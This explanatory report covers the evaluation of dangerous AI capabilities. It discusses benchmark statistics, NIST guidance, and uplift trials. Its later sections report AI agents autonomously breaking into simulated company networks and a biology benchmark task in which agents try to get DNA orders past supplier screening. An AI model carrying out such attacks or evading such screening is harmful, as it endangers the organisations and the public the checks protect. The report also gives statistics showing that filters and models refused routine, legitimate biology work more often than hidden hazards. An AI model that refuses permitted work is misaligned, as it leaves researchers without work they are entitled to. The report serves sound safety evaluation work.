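Evaluators often estimate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, this method gives 5 points of uncertainty for a benchmark accuracy that the company knows exactly. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

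A company that wants to know about hospital software in general needs generalised accuracy, and 100 questions may be too few. If it had promised stronger safeguards at 55%, a score of 50% would not show whether the model was above or below that threshold. Narrowing the confidence interval to 3 points either way would take almost 1,100 questions for a model that always solves the same half. Setting aside 75 of the 100 questions for adjustments would leave only 25 for the final score and double the standard error to 10 points.

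Even a narrow interval applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the score will overstate how well the model finds real flaws, no matter how many planted ones the company uses.

### The generalised linear mixed model

These calculations treat each AI model separately. When evaluators have results from several models, they can also use a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. A common simple form is:

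> log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βᵢ + uⱼ

- pᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly. The left-hand side converts it to log-odds, which can take any value. A chance of 50% becomes 0.
- α is the log-odds for a reference model on a question of typical difficulty.
- βᵢ is how much more or less capable model *i* is than the reference model.
- uⱼ is how easy question *j* is. It is a random effect, meaning that the evaluator treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, usually with a bell-shaped spread of difficulty.

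With α at 0, the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| | Hard question (u = −2) | Typical question (u = 0) | Easy question (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (β = 0) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| More capable model (β = 1) | 27% | 73% | 95% |

The evaluator estimates generalised accuracy by averaging a model's chance of success over the whole spread of difficulty, including difficulties that no benchmark question has.

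Evaluators can add terms to a statistical model to suit their data. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six Gemini models on 428 questions, with random effects for each question and each of the nine subtests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random effect for each prompt because its researchers ran the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. *HiBayES* (2025) provides a software package for a related family of methods.

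Keller and colleagues tested their generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but its confidence intervals were narrower, so a developer could learn more from the same number of expensive questions.

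The narrower intervals come from stronger assumptions. In the simple form above, a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. A model that had seen the answer in training would break that assumption. The model that always solves half the questions and never the rest also fits badly, because a chance of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds. NIST says that GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions, and that these checks can reveal problems with a benchmark's design.

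The analysis also measured variation that average scores don't show. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to a repeated question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. For two hazardous tasks with the same average score, retrying would help an attacker more on the one where answers to the same question varied more.

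On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers' labels may be wrong. Either explanation would make it harder to follow AI 800-1's advice to start with easy hazard tests, because experts usually judge difficulty by what people find hard. None of the three benchmarks measures a hazardous capability directly, so someone still needs to check whether hazard tests show the same mismatch.

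A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can't make up for too little data. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used one to compare models that answered yes/no questions about 200 papers, and found no evidence that four of them differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That doesn't show the models are equally good. A company that finds no significant difference between its new model and a proxy model should check how large a difference its test could have detected before it reuses the old safeguards.

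### Leaked questions, faulty questions and saturation

All these statistics depend on the assumptions that a correct answer reflects ability and that the marking is right. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, shows how both assumptions can fail. A model has to repair a fault in a program, and software tests the repair. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024 by having software developers screen the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

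OpenAI audited 138 problems from a benchmark that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these problems, about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The company also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, which evaluators call contamination.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty problems are especially common among those that models keep failing. But the 82 faulty problems are still more than 16% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%.

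Contamination usually raises scores and faulty tests usually lower them, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out, and they can even reinforce each other. When a test accepts only one way of solving a problem, the benchmark rewards memory over skill, because a model that has memorised the published solution passes while one that works out a different correct solution fails.

A faulty test of hazardous capabilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm, although a model that has memorised a dangerous fact can still repeat it to an attacker. Contamination is a bigger problem for indirect tests such as WMDP, because a model that has merely memorised the answers may lack the hazardous knowledge they are supposed to indicate.

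Marking errors can distort some results more than others. Princeton University researchers found mistakes in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. If a model is confident and right but the answer key is wrong, the model looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks that people had verified, almost every model scored better at predicting its own success.

Evaluators can look for faulty questions by reading those that capable models fail. Difficulty estimates from a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can also help find faulty questions. Evaluators can keep the questions or answers private to prevent contamination. NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing solutions only on request, or making them harder for software to collect.

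When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders can't find faults in them. The obvious compromise is to let an independent auditor inspect them. This matters most for weapons benchmarks, because their developers can't publish much.

Even a private benchmark with perfect marking will eventually saturate. In the GLMM example, the same gain in ability adds 23 percentage points on a typical question but only 7 on an easy one, so once most questions are easy for the best models, a large improvement barely changes the score. Faults in the benchmark also matter more when scores are near the top. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a difference between 96% and 97% may reflect errors in the keys more than differences between the models.

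The International Network advises evaluators to check for saturation before they choose a benchmark. Harder questions solve the problem for a while, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so a developer should run both versions on at least one model. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a harder test.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

In July 2026 NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that addresses contamination (NIST, 2026). Organisations give NIST datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task for models to perform. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in an environment that prevents the data from being used to train any model. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard showing each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

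This removes two common problems with benchmark scores. Models can't have trained on the questions, and every developer faces the same data and scoring. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

At launch, the programme had three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests involve analysing images related to quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. None measures whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The genomics test has little bearing on biological misuse, because interpreting genomic images is very different from making a pathogen.

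NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks. It hopes some generalisation will be possible with many more datasets, and is aiming for hundreds. In the terms of AI 800-3, the programme can report benchmark accuracy now but has too few tasks to say much about AI ability in general.

NIST's design could still suit hazardous-capability tests. The agency already protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. That protection might be enough for some of the cyber tests described in AI 800-1, but classified questions about weapons would need more.

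### What commenters wanted changed

The Princeton researchers' main objection to AI 800-2 was that it treats repeated runs as an optional setting, chiefly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to require repeated runs, because a single run can't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones. Developers can fix or avoid failures that always occur on the same tasks, but they can't predict failures that change from run to run.

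Their evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their twelve measures is how consistently a model succeeds or fails at the same task:

> consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, while one with a 50% chance on every task scores 0, although both have the same average accuracy. The measure needs many runs. With the five per task that the researchers used, the 50% model would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance alone produces some uneven results.

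The Princeton researchers mainly had in mind organisations that want to rely on an AI agent. For misuse, an unreliable model can be more dangerous than a reliable one. Given twenty attempts at each of the 100 programs, the model that always solves the same half still finds only 50 flaws, while the model with a 50% chance on each attempt finds practically all 100. A developer that ran each test once would see no difference between the two. Repeated runs are therefore at least as important for hazard tests as for the uses the researchers had in mind.

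They also asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as averages, and to treat transcripts as essential for checking safety. They called their findings preliminary because they had used few benchmarks.

Eighteen civil-society groups objected that NIST had left out discrimination. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance described applying the draft guidance to a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most.

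The groups want Practice 1.1 to list discriminatory outputs as a type of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would record whether a benchmark can detect unequal treatment. The groups also want NIST to support new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment, because existing ones were not designed to find this kind of harm.

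The objection applies to deliberate misuse as well as to discrimination. A company could follow all nine practices and never test for its most serious threat, because AI 800-2 explains how to measure something well but leaves the choice of harm to the evaluator. For misuse, AI 800-1 fills much of that gap with threat profiles. The housing test also produced two practical lessons for hazard tests: manual checks found errors that automatic scoring had missed, and an evaluation can stop working when a company retires the AI model used for scoring.

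In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asked how often evaluators should repeat their tests, since developers keep updating models after release. It also asked for results that insurers and other non-technical readers could understand.

NIST has apparently not published a later draft, so it has not formally answered any of these requests. CAISI also said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders mostly know about those that commenters released themselves. In August, NIST (2026) opened a draft of a separate framework, AI 200-2, for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

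The International Network's guide partly meets Princeton's request. It recommends several trials per question and suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessments, but it refers readers to other work, including that of Rabanser and colleagues, for more on agent reliability. It doesn't take up the civil-society groups' proposals on discrimination.

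## Tests in which an AI agent carries out tasks

The benchmarks described so far mostly test how a model answers questions. Someone who misuses a model may instead want it to carry out a task by running commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next. A model set up to do this is called an agent, and the software that connects it to its tools is called a scaffold, or harness.

Evaluators have to let an agent act to find out how well it works, because written answers are a poor guide. A model might describe every stage of an attack correctly, but misread an error message or forget what it has already tried when carrying it out. Another might make many mistakes but use the computer's responses to correct them.

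NIST AI 800-1 lists tests in a computer environment as a separate type. The evaluator gives the model a task, ordinary operating-system tools and sometimes a network of other machines. The score can then depend on whether the agent had a certain effect on that environment. In the hospital case, the evaluator could put an invented patient record on a protected server and use software to check automatically whether the agent retrieved it. The agent would get no credit for a convincing but false report that it had.

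A pass-or-fail score needs interpretation, because an agent may pass by exploiting a mistake in the test's setup or fail just one step short of finishing. Evaluators can give partial credit for intermediate steps. They can also have an expert review what the agent did, which NIST lists as another way to grade.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable computer system. The agent passes if it submits the flag within a set number of messages. Many of these tasks come from hacking competitions for students or professionals. NIST warns that they are designed to be solvable and involve smaller, simpler programs than real attacks do. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from a high score alone that an agent could break into real systems.

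The scores are more useful for comparisons. A new model that does worse than publicly available ones probably isn't much better at finding real flaws. A model that fails puzzles that experts solve quickly will probably also fail real tasks that take experts far longer. Both inferences assume that the puzzles and the real tasks need similar skills, so NIST suggests asking several independent experts whether they do.

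NIST also asks evaluators to consider breadth and depth when they choose cyber tests. Breadth is how well the test tasks cover the real-world tasks of concern. For example, a model's skill at finding errors in how programs use memory is weak evidence about whether it can find design flaws in a login system. Depth is whether the tasks have enough levels of difficulty to track progress, including room to improve on the best current score. Evaluators can add levels by varying how much they tell the model about the flaw it has to exploit.

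The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suit specialists with at least ten years' experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

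AISI also uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes an expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

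The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computation. AISI could therefore conclude that the model had exceeded the earlier trend, but not by how much.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether agents can do this. It imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent has to steal protected data from an internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

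The steps fall into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far a failed attempt got. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the agent had a standard set of security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens per run. A token is a short piece of text, and the limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further training, succeeded in 6 of 10. The table includes later models and two other ranges. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial equipment, and Zero Energy is a harder company network.

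| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
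| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The average number of steps doesn't show how much the attempts varied. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

Small gains in reliability can produce large gains on a long task. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 is:

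> p³²

If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, it finishes the task only 3% of the time. It needs about a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. These figures aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, because real steps aren't independent and an agent can often retry. But they show why a developer shouldn't find a completion rate of zero very reassuring when the agent gets most of the way through the task.

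Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer checkpoint's higher score on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck, although that checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. A developer who tests only the first version of a model could miss such an improvement.

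GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI thinks cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can't assume a model is harmless just because nobody trained it to hack.

AISI also tested two open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going, and the range can't show which. If the model lacks the skill, an attacker who has it could do that step for the model.

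### What a defended network would add

In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alerts. No one watches for intruders, and there is no defensive software. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

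AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps to be closer to a well-defended network. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help.

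Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is too large to be chance.

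GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest attack. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

Zero Energy still differs from a defended company. It has automated protection on its machines, but nobody investigates alerts or removes an intruder. It has no real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. OpenAI's safeguards were disabled. Because of a configuration error, the agents also started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI plans to correct the error and to run separate tests for agents that start outside the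 network and agents that start inside it.

AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the agents' performance. That is reasonable for the network they faced. But the configuration error made the task easier, so the agents might have done worse against the network AISI meant to build.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results also don't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. To interpret the score for the hospital profile,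 a developer would therefore need to know how well hospitals of that kind defend themselves.

### How OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level

OpenAI had already used tests of this kind to assess GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 became its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the launch document that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

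On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By the launch, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Failing to rule out a capability takes much less evidence than concluding that a model has it, and a developer that waits for the firmer conclusion before preparing its safeguards may prepare them too late.

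In one test, an expert-led assessment of operating systems, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and wrote a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The attack could give someone with limited access to a machine more control over it.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, has a suite called FrontierCyber that uses real systems grouped by how difficult the testers expect them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the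 hardest group.

The table compares this evidence with each part of the threshold.

| Part of the threshold | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finds previously unknown flaws | Several in operating systems | OpenAI has withheld the product names, so outsiders can't check them |
| Develops new ways to exploit them | A working attack on a hardened operating-system core | This is a single case |
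| Works on many well-protected systems | Irregular's results on browsers, phones and databases | No success on fully hardened targets |
| Needs no guidance at each step | AISI's later results on Zero Energy | It is unclear how much experts guided the model in OpenAI's own test |

The third part is the most debatable. Irregular's results support the decision if "well-protected" means protected as well as most important systems are, but not if it means fully hardened. OpenAI's choice seems reasonable, because a working attack proves an ability, while a failed attempt may only reflect limited time or tools. The Zero Energy results, published about three months later, also support OpenAI's choice.

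OpenAI went ahead with the release even though the model had crossed the threshold, but it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions by users or by the model itself. Inside the company, it isolated Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypted saved copies, and monitored everything the models did, including their written reasoning. It also required a model to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

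Similar scores don't always lead to similar decisions. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's comparable results on cyber benchmarks as evidence that Anthropic was exaggerating. The same scores could equally be a reason for more caution with GPT-5.5. A precise threshold written in advance limits this kind of dispute.

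### ABC-Bench and the steps of a biological task

In biology, an agent can design DNA on a computer or control laboratory equipment, but evaluators can't test whether it could make a pathogen by letting it try. *ABC-Bench*, published in June 2026 by researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation Active Site, tests three steps that an attacker and an honest biologist might both need. The table compares the benchmark's seven design principles with what it achieves.

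| Principle | How far ABC-Bench meets it |
|---|---|
| Measure dual-use abilities without spreading dangerous information | The tasks use standard laboratory techniques, and one tests a security control |
| Test models as agents | The agents can run code and use biology software |
| Cover diverse abilities | Partly: there are only three tasks |
| Cover the steps of a path to harm | Partly: several steps are missing |
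| Score objectively and reproducibly | Software checks the agents' designs and code |
| Allow many tests quickly | Yes, apart from the laboratory experiments |
| Include precisely described human baselines | Yes, but with only 9 to 13 people per task |

In the first task, Fragment Design, the agent designs pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join. In Screening Evasion, it must get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to spot dangerous sequences. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a robot that joins DNA pieces.

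The human experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, and had to know how to program. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours on the tasks in total.

| Task | Experts' average score (out of 1) | Best AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | Models did worse here than on the other tasks |
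| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1 |

The models did best on tasks with published methods and worst on tasks that required them to invent one. Each task required programming as well as biology, and some of the experts' errors were in the code, so their low scores don't mean they were poor biologists. A team with a biologist and a programmer might have done much better, so the comparison probably overstates what a model would add to an organised group.

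*ABC-Bench* reports that all eight tested models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. This can't be right for Screening Evasion, because three of the models refused every version of it and a fourth refused more than 90%. Refusals also weaken Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design. The model refused over half of that task's samples, and scores are corrected for refusals, so its score reflects only the samples it answered.

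The researchers also checked whether success in the robot simulation carried over to a laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a DNA assembly kit and photographs of the robot, ran the code the model wrote, and sent back any error messages. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than it had in simulation, perhaps because it had not always checked its own work there. Simulated tests can therefore underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it.

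### What a model can do and what it refuses to do

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and a model that accepts every dangerous request may still be useless to an attacker. Developers also need to know whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the request, since the filter isn't part of the model.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of refusal. It has 61 Routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 Red-Team tasks, which are fictional requests that conceal a biological hazard. One Routine task is to design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers might. The hazard in a Red-Team task becomes clear only when the agent analyses the accompanying data.

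The team ran every task three times on 16 combinations of model and scaffold. Ideally, a system would refuse most Red-Team tasks and few Routine ones, which are legitimate work. But nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Combinations that refused more Routine tasks also tended to refuse more Red-Team ones (correlation 0.91). This suggests that the systems mostly reacted to the wording of requests and seldom identified the hazard.

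Most refusals came from the companies' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. In another version of the test, agents only judged whether someone should accept the task. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% before. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary, because the filters left few decisions for the agents to make.

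The Red-Team set measures the ability to recognise a hidden danger, so a high score would be good news, whereas a high score on ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion would be a warning. A developer therefore shouldn't use BioSecBench-Refusal as evidence that a model can't help with biological misuse.

NIST suggests considering tests at several levels: the model without safeguards, the model with them, and the complete product. Testing the model without safeguards shows what someone could do with a stolen copy, while testing the complete product is closest to showing what an ordinary customer could do. AISI tested at the first level when it disabled the safeguards for Zero Energy. Outside researchers often have access only to the complete product, as the ABC-Bench results show, so their tests may be unable to measure the ability at all.

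### Getting a model's best performance

Even a model that never refuses may do badly if elicitation is weak. Elicitation matters more for agents than for written questions because more can go wrong. An agent may lack a tool, run out of tokens or lose important information during a long task.

Access to tools can by itself greatly improve a model's performance. In joint pilot studies, the US and UK institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software. NIST suggests giving agents tools comparable to an expert's, telling them which tools they have, and reading the records of failed runs to see which other tools they tried to use.

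An agent's score also depends on how much computation it can use. AISI limits each narrow cyber task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under that limit but succeeded every time without it. On The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that the lower limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. These constraints make sense for tracking a trend, but a developer who wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold needs the highest score the model can get.

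The number of attempts can matter as much as their length. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who runs it ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. A full-length run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a gang with $10,000 could afford 117 attempts and would have a 97% chance of at least one success. This calculation applies only where failed attempts do the gang little harm.

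The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, commented on NIST's first draft in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*. It recommended assessing a model's abilities both on their own and in combination with tools and scaffolding. Comparing the results would show how much of the danger comes from software that others could add after release.

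The second draft partly addresses this. NIST recommends testing the model during training, after training and as part of a larger system. For cyber tests, it also suggests publishing experiments that show how much each elicitation technique contributed. It doesn't ask for two separate scores, so a developer can follow the guidance and report only one.

Testers will rarely match everything an attacker could try, because people keep finding new ways to use a model after its release. Testers also limit some tests deliberately. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which a real attacker would have. Two months earlier, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) had described tighter controls on internet access following a test in which agents acted against real people.

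NIST gives no formula for allowing for this gap, but it suggests forecasting how much performance could improve after release as scaffolds get better, and assuming a larger gain if existing scaffolds may not suit the new model. The invented company could look up how much its previous model's score on the same hospital tests rose in the year after release. If the rise was 15 percentage points and the company had promised stronger safeguards at 55%, a new model that scored 45% would already need them.

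## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Agent tests measure what a model can do without a person, which makes sense for an attack that a model could carry out alone. But someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work, and may misunderstand good advice or never think to ask for it. An uplift study therefore tests the person and the model together. Researchers let some participants use a model, give the others only the resources they would have without it, and compare how well the two groups do.

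NIST considers these studies generally more reliable than experts' opinions of a model's answers, because they directly measure what people can achieve with the model's help.

### How to design an uplift study

One of the invented company's tests was whether its model could guide a moderately skilled person through a defended network. The company could recruit people with that level of skill and have a computer randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic AI users might all choose the model, and nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the model or from their experience.

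The control group has ordinary internet access because a criminal gang already has it. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the marginal risk for this task. The outcome measured should come from the threat profile, and here it could be whether a participant retrieves an invented patient record without alerting the defenders. A written quiz would be easier to mark, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether the gang could carry out the attack.

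NIST describes three types of uplift study for chemical and biological threats. The first covers tasks done on a computer. The second covers a whole attack, from idea to release, but only on paper. The third takes place in a laboratory and is the most informative and the most expensive.

NIST wants enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. Suppose a model raises the success rate from *p₁* to *p₂*. For a 90% chance of detecting the increase with a standard one-sided test, each group needs roughly this many people:

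> n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting an increase in success rate from 20% to 40% takes about 86 people per group. Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% takes about 470, although both are doublings. Trials of difficult tasks therefore need to be very large, and the most dangerous tasks tend to be difficult.

Trials should give participants as much time as an attacker would have. If researchers have to fit a project of several weeks into a few hours, they should make the task smaller. Laboratory studies should also leave time for several attempts, because people typically improve a lot after their first failures.

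Participants should have the same skills as the attacker in the threat profile, and NIST prefers to check this with a preliminary test rather than by asking people how skilled they are. Participants also need time to get used to the model, because a trial of people who have hardly used AI could understate the danger from someone who uses it every day.

Researchers also have to stop the groups from sharing information. If model users pass on what they have learned, the control group does better and the model looks less useful than it is.

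Average scores can hide the most important result. Suppose the model raises the average only from 30 to 32, but three participants who use it complete the whole task and nobody in the control group does. NIST suggests paying particular attention to such high performers, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. But there are few high performers, so chance affects their number more than it affects the average score.

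NIST suggests recording participants' speed, confidence and motivation as well as whether they complete the task. Changes in motivation could show whether a model lowers motivational barriers, an effect that question-based benchmarks can't measure.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

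The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The design follows much of NIST's advice. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the researchers blocked messaging services for everyone and AI tools for the control group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

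The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without, so a figure above 1 means people with models succeeded more often.

| Task | Ratio of success rates | 95% confidence interval |
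|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
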